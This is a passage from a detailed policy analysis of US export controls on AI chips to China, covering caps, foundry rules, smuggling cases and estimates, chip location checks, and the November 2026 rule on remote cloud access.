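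The rule expressed the quota as 790 million TPP. At the H100's rating of 15,824, that is

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 50,000 chips.

There were several ways round the cap. Globes' *How will US graphics chips restrictions affect Israel?* explains that a country could double it by signing a security agreement with Washington. A company with special approved status could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years. Large American cloud companies could also build in the middle tier, but had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country.

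Israeli companies objected that they would need American permission to buy chips partly developed in Israel. An industry source quoted in Shilov's *New export regs may see Israel requiring a license* exaggerated in saying that every processor bound for Israel would need a regulator's approval. Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips needed no licence and did not count towards the cap, and most universities and hospitals would have stayed below that number. The rule would mainly have affected countries that hoped to host very large data centres.

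The rule drew protests from industry and American partners, and the Trump administration never enforced it. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November 2026, removing the tiers and caps but keeping the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. BIS still sorts countries by risk. Its new licence requirement covers Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and the commerce secretary can add others. BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under American export rules.

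### The Gulf deals and Pax Silica

The Trump administration replaced caps with individual deals for the Gulf states. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as the ones it would build at home with American chips. That November the administration allowed the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions.

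A much larger deal followed on 23 November 2026, when the United States approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026), up to 200,000 will go to data centres that American companies own, and the rest to QAI, a Qatari state company. If QAI's 100,000 chips are as fast as Nvidia's B200, they equal about 230,000 H100s, more than four times the old quota for the whole country.

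The investment promises bring money to the United States but don't keep chips out of China. American ownership of the data centres does more for security, because American law binds the operator directly. Still, a government that has paid heavily for access, and hopes to buy more, has a reason to prevent diversion.

In December 2025 the State Department also launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that promised to cooperate on supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed its first declaration, and Qatar and the Emirates joined the following month. The Netherlands and Taiwan took part in the first meeting without signing. The declaration isn't binding and gives no member a veto over another's sales, so Pax Silica is much looser than CoCom.

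Membership has not protected these countries from American controls. The November 2026 rule requires licences for chips going to Singapore and, except for preapproved companies, to the Emirates. It has also caused trouble for chip designers in Israel.

### Who may have a chip made

A chip plant cannot always tell how fast a customer's chip will be, because the design file may not make this clear and a contract may prevent the plant from studying it. Huawei exploited this weakness to get processor parts from TSMC through another company. The January 2025 presumption therefore relies on the manufacturing process, which the plant does know. It treats an unapproved designer's processor as controlled if the processor is made with 16- or 14-nanometre technology or finer.

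The presumption is easiest to overcome if BIS has approved the designer. BIS's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 740* (2025) listed 33 approved designers in May 2025. Most were American, such as Nvidia, Apple and Tesla, but the list also included Japan's Sony, Germany's Infineon and Taiwan's MediaTek. None were from mainland China or Israel.

Other designers can count as "authorized" if they are based in Taiwan, a Group A:1 country (mostly members of the Wassenaar Arrangement) or a Group A:5 country (close American partners). They must also have no parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, and must give the plant information that it passes to BIS. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) requires that, after 31 December 2026, a designer must also have applied for approval, and limits its authorized status to 180 days from then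 on. Designers in these places will therefore eventually need BIS's approval to be sure of avoiding the presumption.

Until November 2026, a designer with neither status could instead rely on the plant or an approved packager to attest to the chip's low transistor count. The new rule removed this option for designers located in, or owned from, Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 or the five newly controlled countries, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Plants now also need a licence to send such a designer's advanced chips anywhere in the world.

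Israel does not belong to Wassenaar and is in neither A:1 nor A:5, so its chip designers can't be authorized. They can't use the attestations either, because Israel is in D:4, a group BIS set up over missile technology. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for any Israeli designer that BIS has not already approved. Yet on 30 November, less than two weeks after the rule took effect, Nvidia announced that its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its newest chips in Israel by 2030. An Israeli start-up may find it easier to rent Nvidia's best chips than to have a much weaker chip of its own made in Taiwan.

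TSMC responded by halting some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets an American licence. According to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), this will mostly limit Chinese designers to much older 28- and 40-nanometre technology. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC also held shipments for designers outside China while it checked the new requirements. A source told Nikkei that the delays would affect phone and car chips and hurt start-ups in many Asian countries. 이's *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026) reports fears in South Korea of losses for Samsung's contract manufacturing business and Korean packagers. TSMC's quick response suggests the rule works where a plant depends on American tools, but much of the harm falls on companies in friendly countries.

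### Whether the suppliers will stay together

People who expect the coalition to hold usually argue that its members face a common threat. This argument is most convincing for Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, and for Japan. China has also put economic pressure on Japan's chip industry. In September 2026 the Japanese government protested against Chinese measures that will limit Japan's exports of a chemical used in chipmaking, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026). Such pressure may make Japan more willing to restrict China, but it also increases the economic harm Japan risks by doing so.

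The argument is weaker in Europe. Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) quotes the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington research institute, as saying that Europe's main security problem is Russia and that Europeans have reason to suspect the United States of accommodating it. CoCom's members, by contrast, agreed on which country's military threatened them.

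Those who expect the coalition to break up point to lost sales. Toolmakers use Chinese revenue to pay for the research that keeps them ahead, and ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that cutting off sales will push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster. But China's share of ASML's revenue fell from nearly a third in 2025 to 19 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, though Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials depend more on China.

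The EUV ban has lasted seven years, under three Dutch prime ministers, including a period when Chinese demand for ASML's other machines was enormous. It probably lasted partly because ASML had no competitor to take the business. American and Japanese companies do compete to sell etching and deposition tools, so Bown's warning that one country's restraint may only hand sales to another applies to them. A common rule would remove that worry, which supports the MATCH Act's aim, though not its deadline.

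American policy on chips makes it harder to win support for such a rule. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch lawmaker, complains that Washington wants to stop European machine sales while letting American companies sell AI chips to China. Nvidia says it has stopped selling H200s there, but the licensing policy still allows the sales. The AI Overwatch Act, part of the same defence package, would address only part of the complaint. It would block Nvidia's Blackwell chips for at least 18 months, but the H200 is one generation older.

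The coalition therefore looks fairly secure for EUV machines, which the Dutch chose to restrict, and for advanced chips and memory as long as their makers need American tools. It looks less secure for older DUV machines and their maintenance, where the Netherlands has more to lose and doesn't accept the American case. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the MATCH Act with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

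## Diversion of chips to China

Restricted chips can reach China through resale even if every supplier government makes its own companies comply with the controls. Diversion means moving a controlled item to a buyer or use for which it was not licensed. Chinese companies have also obtained American computing power legally. They imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 restriction, they may buy H200s under licence, and until November 2026 they could generally rent faster chips in foreign data centres.

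A legal shipment can become diversion later, because American rules apply to every resale. For example, when Malaysian companies could still buy H100s without a licence, they needed one to send the chips on to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the companies that build its chips into servers are liable for a later resale only if they had "knowledge" of the plan. These companies must ask questions when an order looks suspicious, and may not deliberately avoid learning the answers.

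Selling restricted chips inside China breaks no Chinese law, so sellers there have little need to hide. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) reports 132 listings for these chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.

### The prosecutions

American prosecutors describe broadly similar schemes. Someone orders servers and names a customer in a country to which they can be exported without a licence. The servers go there, and a broker or freight company sends them on to China. The Soviet Union used middlemen in neutral countries in much the same way.

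US authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a small California company called Earthmade Computer, on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors accuse Lui of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China while telling manufacturers that the users were in Malaysia and Singapore, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). One order, worth about $7.6 million, was for 27 servers with H100 chips. A packing list gave their destination as Kuala Lumpur, but prosecutors cite an email in which an alleged accomplice told a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. The newspaper could not reach Lui for comment.

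Nvidia called smuggling "a losing proposition, legally, economically, and technically" in a statement quoted in Cybernews' *US arrests tech executive over alleged $300M GPU diversion to China*. If the charges are right, the smuggling in this case did not lose money for some time, since Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian companies in 2024 alone.

The largest case concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Wally Liaw, a sales manager named Steven Chang and a contractor named Willy Sun with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers. Prosecutors allege that a front company ordered far more servers than it could store or use, and that brokers sent most of them to China. When a US official came to inspect the servers in December 2025, the conspirators allegedly presented dummy servers instead.

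Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to smuggle and to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The plea does not establish the guilt of Liaw or Chang, or the full $2.5 billion. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Super Micro points out that it is not a defendant. It dismissed Sun and cut ties with Liaw and Chang.

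Some cases are smaller but better established. A plea deal involving the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. In another case, the US Department of Justice alleges that three people used the names of Thai companies as the supposed buyers of servers bound for China. Singapore charged three people with fraud in February 2025 over $390 million of servers, and Taiwan indicted nine in September 2026 over Nvidia's newer B300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

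### Megaspeed

The largest suspected diversion case in which prosecutors have announced no charges involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but that Nvidia had found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other roughly 50,000 may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage, in transit or somewhere Nvidia did not look.

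The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the official timeline. Commerce began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. In November 2026 the two departments promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

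On 23 November, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List, citing a risk of diversion. This standard is much lower than criminal proof. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked in public whether Nvidia had known its customer. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Nvidia had recently formed a committee to oversee export compliance. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that its former executive Alice Huang left in August 2025.

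Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks the US blacklisting of Megaspeed will hardly affect its access to Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department left out a designation that would have extended the listing to goods made abroad, and most of these chips come from Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that another rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. The listing adds a presumption that officials will refuse Megaspeed a licence. The omission therefore matters mainly for less advanced goods.

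### Huawei's dies from TSMC

A company can also divert chips before they are finished. A die is the piece of silicon that carries a processor's circuits. Export controls have restricted TSMC from making advanced dies for Huawei since 2020. But in October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found a die from TSMC.

TSMC had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC alerted the US government, stopped supplying Sophgo and said it had sent nothing to Huawei since September 2020. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025 without having to prove the company's role in court. BIS announced the new checks on foundries the same day in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025). In April, Reuters reported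 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. Huawei's later 910C processor uses two, so they would supply about a million processors. The 910C is slower than an H100 and some dies fail in packaging, but this one deception could still rival all the smuggling of finished Nvidia chips. CNAS counts the dies separately from its estimate of smuggled chips.

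### Estimating the total

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power used for AI, combines two indirect estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026). It measures a mix of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power.

Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling to China starts with allegations from 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that total. Epoch AI lowers the figure because some allegations are false or exaggerated and some chips never reached China, then raises it to account for undiscovered smuggling.

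A simplified version shows which assumption matters most. Suppose that three-quarters of the alleged Super Micro chips and half of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China, along with all the others. That makes about 190,000 H100-equivalents. If reports are 80 per cent accurate and a quarter of all smuggling has come to light, the total is

190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000.

The estimated total ranges from 190,000, if four-fifths of the smuggling has been detected, to 1.5 million, if only a tenth has. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and nearly the same range. Epoch AI based its detection rate of about a quarter partly on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are detected, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

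The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporters found about 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, some with dozens of chips and others with orders for thousands. This method gives a median of 700,000 chips, with an even wider range. Averaging the two simulations gives a median of 660,000 through 2025 and a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging also narrows the range, so the result may look more certain than it is.

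China had acquired roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories. If it also smuggled in 660,000, smuggled chips would account for about a third of the total. At the top of the range, they would account for most of China's AI computing power.

CNAS had estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, but thought a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand was possible. It modelled small purchases through shell companies and larger ones through real cloud companies that send some of their chips on to China. The table gives medians, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets, both compiled by Epoch AI.

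| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The medians are fairly close but not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's method for counting sellers. Smuggled computing power rose faster than the number of smuggled chips in 2025 because smugglers switched to Nvidia's faster B200s. Demand for smuggled chips also rose when the United States restricted the H20 that April, and the Financial Times reported more than $1 billion in sales over the next three months.

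Customs records provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion gap, because smugglers have to hide the destination from Malaysian officials but can declare the goods openly in China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or fewer if the importers declared the higher prices that smuggled chips fetch.

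But the customs records do not show which chips the servers contained. Two countries can also record the same legal shipment differently, especially if one of them is only a transit point. Servers that went through Thailand or Singapore would not appear in the comparison.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington research institute, expected smuggling to provide only 7 per cent of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports the forecast but not the reasoning behind it. The forecast probably differs from Epoch AI's estimate partly because the institute counts computing power rented abroad, which it expected to provide nearly a third of the total, whereas Epoch AI counts only chips inside China. If rentals had been a third of the total in 2025, Epoch AI's 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents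 would have been 24 per cent of it. For the same smuggled chips to make up 7 per cent, China's total would have to more than triple, to about 9.4 million H100-equivalents. A lower estimate of past smuggling, or the recent arrests, could account for the rest of the difference.

### Licences and inspections

The November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, three other countries and the United Arab Emirates lets officials ask, before the chips leave, who the buyer is and whether it has a building for the servers. Previously, officials could investigate sales like those in the Earthmade case only afterwards, often years later.

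BIS also stated that exporters had always needed a licence for chips bought on behalf of a Chinese-owned company, wherever the chips were going. According to Holland & Knight, BIS told companies that had read the rule more narrowly to disclose their violations.

Smugglers can still lie in a licence application or move to a country to which chips can be exported without a licence. The exemption for American-owned buyers in five of these countries is another risk, since several of the alleged schemes began in the United States. However, investigators can check exporters' reports on sales under the exemption.

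Records help only if somebody checks them. BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025, of which about $55 million went to enforcement. CNAS estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million in profit from three cases. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for the 2027 financial year. More inspectors would help, but they must switch equipment on as well as read its labels, because dummy servers like those alleged could pass a check of labels alone.

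An official could also name a few chips at random and give the owner a day or two to send them to an American embassy. Avellar and Grunewald think this would disturb data centres little, because they replace faulty chips anyway. If a share f of the owner's chips is missing and officials request n of them, the chance of asking for at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 37 per cent of the chips were missing, as the Megaspeed figures would imply, ten requests would have a 99 per cent chance of including a missing chip. If only 1 per cent were missing, the chance would be just under 10 per cent. The method is therefore good at catching large-scale diversion, but it requires a register of who owns each chip, which BIS does not yet have.

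Seizures alone would have to be very frequent to make smuggling unprofitable. Smuggled chips sell for roughly 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A smuggler whose only cost is the chips would break even after losing a third of shipments at the lower price, or half at the higher price. Prison sentences and cancelled supply contracts therefore have to provide most of the deterrence.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

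Some researchers and members of Congress want chips to report where they are. An advanced AI chip already contains a secret key that it can use to prove its identity. In a location check, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server measures how long the answer takes. No signal can travel through optical fibre faster than about 200,000 kilometres a second. The signal has to go both ways, so

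maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × response time ÷ 2,

or 100 kilometres for every thousandth of a second.

Suppose a server in Singapore gets an answer in 8 milliseconds from a chip that is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. The chip must be within 800 kilometres of the server, or within 1,200 even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there.

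A slow answer proves much less about a chip's location, because the connection may be busy. If chips that really were in Kuala Lumpur sometimes took 25 milliseconds to answer, the server would have to accept answers that slow or wrongly reject those chips. If it accepted them, a chip up to 2,500 kilometres away could pass, including one in Hainan with a fast connection.

*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) simulated this problem on mobile networks. On an ordinary 5G connection, the timing of honest answers varied by about 39 milliseconds, enough to conceal roughly 3,900 kilometres of extra fibre. The paper's alternative reduced the variation to 2.6 milliseconds and rejected every answer from a chip 300 kilometres away. It would require a radio inside each chip's package and a dedicated mobile cell at each site, so it could not help with chips already in use.

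Software checks are cheaper. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that they would cost less than $1 million to develop and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Nvidia has developed a version, but owners choose whether to use it. Rajaraman and colleagues object that an owner who installs such software can also remove it. A smuggler could also evade the check by using unusually fast connections or taking over one of the trusted servers. No check works until a chip is plugged in, so smugglers could divert chips before then.

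These objections are strongest against a check meant to catch everyone. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governments should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than impossible. On that view, a chip that stops responding would prompt an inspection. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in March 2026, would require location checks on exported AI chips.

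### How much leakage matters

If the aim of the controls is to keep AI chips from China's armed forces altogether, they have failed even on the lowest estimate of smuggling, because a weapons laboratory may need only a few hundred chips. Prosecutors also allege that Earthmade sold to the Chinese government.

A control meant to preserve an American lead can work despite more smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, which implies a world total of about 22 million. The United States has received about 72 per cent of the computing power supplied since 2022. If its share was the same at the end of 2025, it had nearly 16 million H100-equivalents. That would be about 13 times China's total without smuggled chips, between 8 and 9 times its total with the median estimate included, and more than 5 times its total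 with the highest estimate.

The median is also comparable to what xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the end of 2025. But no single Chinese developer seems to have bought nearly that many. Sellers told reporters that companies mostly bought a few hundred chips at a time, and sometimes a few thousand. Chips scattered among many buyers are more useful for running models than for training the largest ones.

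The controls do not seem to have caused a general shortage of computing power in China, at least as of September 2024. Smuggled chips cost more to buy, but the Financial Times reported that month that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. However, renting a few chips is much easier than assembling the tens of thousands that a large training run needs. Chinese developers that needed clusters of that size could rent them legally abroad, which made smuggling less necessary.

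## Remote access to chips through the cloud

A company in Shanghai can rent a server in Malaysia and use its AI chips over the internet, without having to smuggle any hardware past customs. Because the chips stay where their owner legally installed them, this kind of remote access is hard to fit into a law built around shipments.

The owner of rented chips can cut off a customer by ending the service, which is easier than recovering chips already sold to a buyer in Shanghai. But the customer keeps whatever it has already produced with the chips. A developer that trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia can download the weights and run the model elsewhere.

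### A service instead of a shipment

BIS advised in January 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". In January 2011, BIS advised that the customer, not the provider, was the exporter of any data on the servers, so the provider did not need deemed-export licences for its foreign technicians who might see the data.

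These opinions probably did little harm at first. The processors in a rented data centre in 2009 were on sale almost everywhere, so a ban on renting them would have denied China very little.

Few Cold War goods could be used from abroad without being exported. A Soviet shipyard could not have operated Toshiba Machine's milling machines from a distance. It could have ordered finished propellers from Japan, but those would have needed an export licence too. The closest parallel is the time-sharing computer, which customers used from remote terminals over telephone lines. Those lines were slow, and a Soviet laboratory could hardly have relied on them for a large secret calculation. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration wanted American universities to keep Soviet-bloc scholars off their new supercomputers, and universities objected. But the scholars had to come to the United States to use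 the machines, so officials could refuse them visas. CoCom's export controls therefore offer little guidance on renting computing power to customers who stay abroad.

In October 2023, BIS wrote that it was concerned China might rent computing power to undermine its AI chip rules and that it was still considering a response, according to Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster*. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule addressed such rentals indirectly. It controlled certain model weights, and BIS would have presumed that some rentals to Chinese developers led to an unlicensed export of those weights.

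In May 2025 BIS warned data centres that training models for Chinese companies could require a licence. Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) explains that the warning relied on older rules about weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. A data centre that trained a shopping chatbot for a Chinese retailer had little reason to think those rules applied.

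### How much Chinese companies rent

Cloud providers do not publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, Cassia King (2026) tried to find upper and lower limits for that amount. King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services left about 16 million, and subtracting the computing power that leading American AI developers use left 11 million. After sorting through Nvidia's smaller customers, King put the rental market at about 9 million.

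Chinese companies could not have rented more than the upper limit, but nothing suggests they rented nearly that much. King's lower limit is 670,000 H100-equivalents, the total from deals that journalists had reported. King thinks the true figure is probably close to this, if the reports are accurate.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published a month earlier, also started from known projects. It gave each a range of possible sizes, added a multiplier for undiscovered rentals, and ran a simulation. The Institute for Progress forecast China's total by adding rented computing power to Chinese-made chips, legal imports and smuggled chips. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports the forecast rented share as a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The underlying numbers in ServerNews' *Китай обходит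 санкции США через облака* give slightly lower shares. ChinaTalk returned to the question in November with a new model.

| Estimate | Rented H100-equivalents | Share of China's AI computing power |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million (0.6–1.8 million) | 37 per cent |
| King, May 2026 | 0.67 million to 9 million | Not given |
| Institute for Progress, for 2026 | 1 million | 22 per cent |
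| Institute for Progress, for 2027 | 2.8 million | 32 per cent |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million | About 20 per cent |

Most of the central estimates are around a million, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers drew on many of the same press reports and sales data. Only ChinaTalk's multiplier, which is a guess, would account for a small cloud company that quietly rents to Chinese customers. The Institute for Progress called for tighter limits on rental alongside its forecast, so the 2027 figure presumably describes what would happen without them. Without those limits, rentals would provide about 43 per cent of the growth in China's computing power between 2026 and 2027.

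Rented chips also matter more than their share of the total suggests, because they tend to be newer and to sit in larger clusters. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that they make up a third of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models. ChinaTalk's November view that large training runs abroad are feasible is more convincing than its April view that the distance from China would prevent them. During training, chips mostly exchange data with other chips in the same building, so a slow connection to China matters little.

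Some of the known deals are large. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) mentions a $1.2 billion agreement that gave the Chinese internet company Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), those chips equal about 34,000 H100s. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs that four Chinese developers had built leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Chinese companies can only get Blackwell chips by renting or smuggling them, and DePue's analysis does not show which the four developers did.

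### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS attached the new requirement to the chips rather than to rental contracts. Since 19 November 2026, anyone who sends an advanced AI chip to a data centre outside the United States has needed a licence if they have "knowledge" that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China.

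Aggregate TPP is the sum of the ratings of all the chips to which those companies have access. For H100s, the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips.

An operator could therefore rent out up to 758 H100s, or 94 full servers of eight. With B200s, the limit is 333 chips. A training run that keeps 10,000 H100s busy for two and a half weeks would take about seven and a half months on 758. The limit is low enough to affect many companies that only want to run a popular model. But it applies to the computing power available at one time, not to the total a customer uses, so a company could rent 750 H100s all year.

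Suppose a Malaysian operator wants to rent 1,200 H100s to a Chinese retailer. The chips have an aggregate TPP of about 19 million, well over the limit. The operator might put 600 at each of two sites, reducing each site's TPP to 9.5 million. But BIS adds the sites together if they are "linked data centres", meaning that they share computing resources or workloads as a single pool. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that a digital link is enough.

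If the sites really are separate, the retailer stays under the limit at both. It could not easily train one large model across them, but it could run a copy of a finished model at each, so the rule is easier to avoid when running models than when training them. BIS will still have to decide how much management software two sites can share before they count as one.

The operator might instead keep everything in one building and rent 600 chips to the retailer and 600 to an unrelated Chinese games company. WilmerHale's account of the rule implies that BIS would add the two customers together and reach 19 million. A summary in National Law Review (2026) describes the limit as applying to access by "a company", which might leave each customer below it. WilmerHale's reading fits the rule's purpose better, because under the other reading an operator could fill an entire data centre with small Chinese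 customers.

If the other customer is a German bank, its 600 chips do not count towards the limit unless it is using them to train a model for the retailer. Holland & Knight points out that BIS includes outside companies that train models for Chinese companies or provide models to them. But once an operator exceeds the limit, the wording covers any advanced chip destined for that data centre, apparently including chips meant for the bank. This gives an operator with many customers a good reason to turn away the largest Chinese ones.

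### Knowledge, recommendations and chips already in place

Under US export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. To show that it lacked knowledge, a chip seller must now obtain the data centre operator's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the operator can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Sellers therefore have much less to gain from not asking, but they still depend on what the operator tells them about its customers, which may be shell companies in other countries.

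BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products and content, such as the next video to watch, but not for systems that generate new content. The data centre may provide computing power above the limit if Chinese customers use it only for recommender systems and the exporter reports the arrangement.

This exception could become very large. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres with Chinese customers in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Such a company does need chips to recommend videos, but it could also use the same chips to train a chatbot, and BIS would have to find out how it was using them.

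The rule also imposes duties after chips are installed. Suppose the German bank leaves and the operator offers the freed chips to the Chinese retailer, whose access then exceeds the limit. BIS treats this change from a permitted to a restricted use as a transfer within the country, which needs a licence even though no server moves. An exporter that the rule allows to ship chips without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement in advance, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

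Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), those that don't obtain one may face restrictions on future chip supplies. BIS will review applications case by case and has not published the factors it will consider. It expects only about a hundred more applications a year.

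The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because a chip in Virginia has not been exported and a transfer within a country counts only if that country is foreign. A Chinese company that loses its servers in Johor could try to rent the same number in Virginia, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this.

### Whether BIS has the authority

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but the Senate has not. The bill would extend the 2018 export control law to the remote use of controlled items. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because the agency thought it needed the authority. Ten months after the House vote, BIS issued the rule although the bill had not become law, and called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls".

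Supporters of the rule can answer that the bill would mainly confirm powers BIS already has. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes it as an attempt to clarify the law. Tan more usefully distinguishes foreign data centres, which BIS can influence by placing conditions on the chips they import, from American ones, over which it has few powers. On that view, Congress needs to act mainly to close off remote access through American data centres, such as those in Virginia.

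BIS's legal position is strongest when it refuses to license a new chip because of how the buyer will use it, which export officials have always considered. Its position is weaker when an operator bought its chips lawfully years ago and has only taken on a new customer. WilmerHale also points out that BIS tells existing data centres to get a licence without identifying the prohibition that the licence would lift.

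Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. BIS now maintains that this requirement has always covered chips for a data centre where such a company is the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, in National Law Review, mocks this as the discovery of a rule that nobody had noticed.

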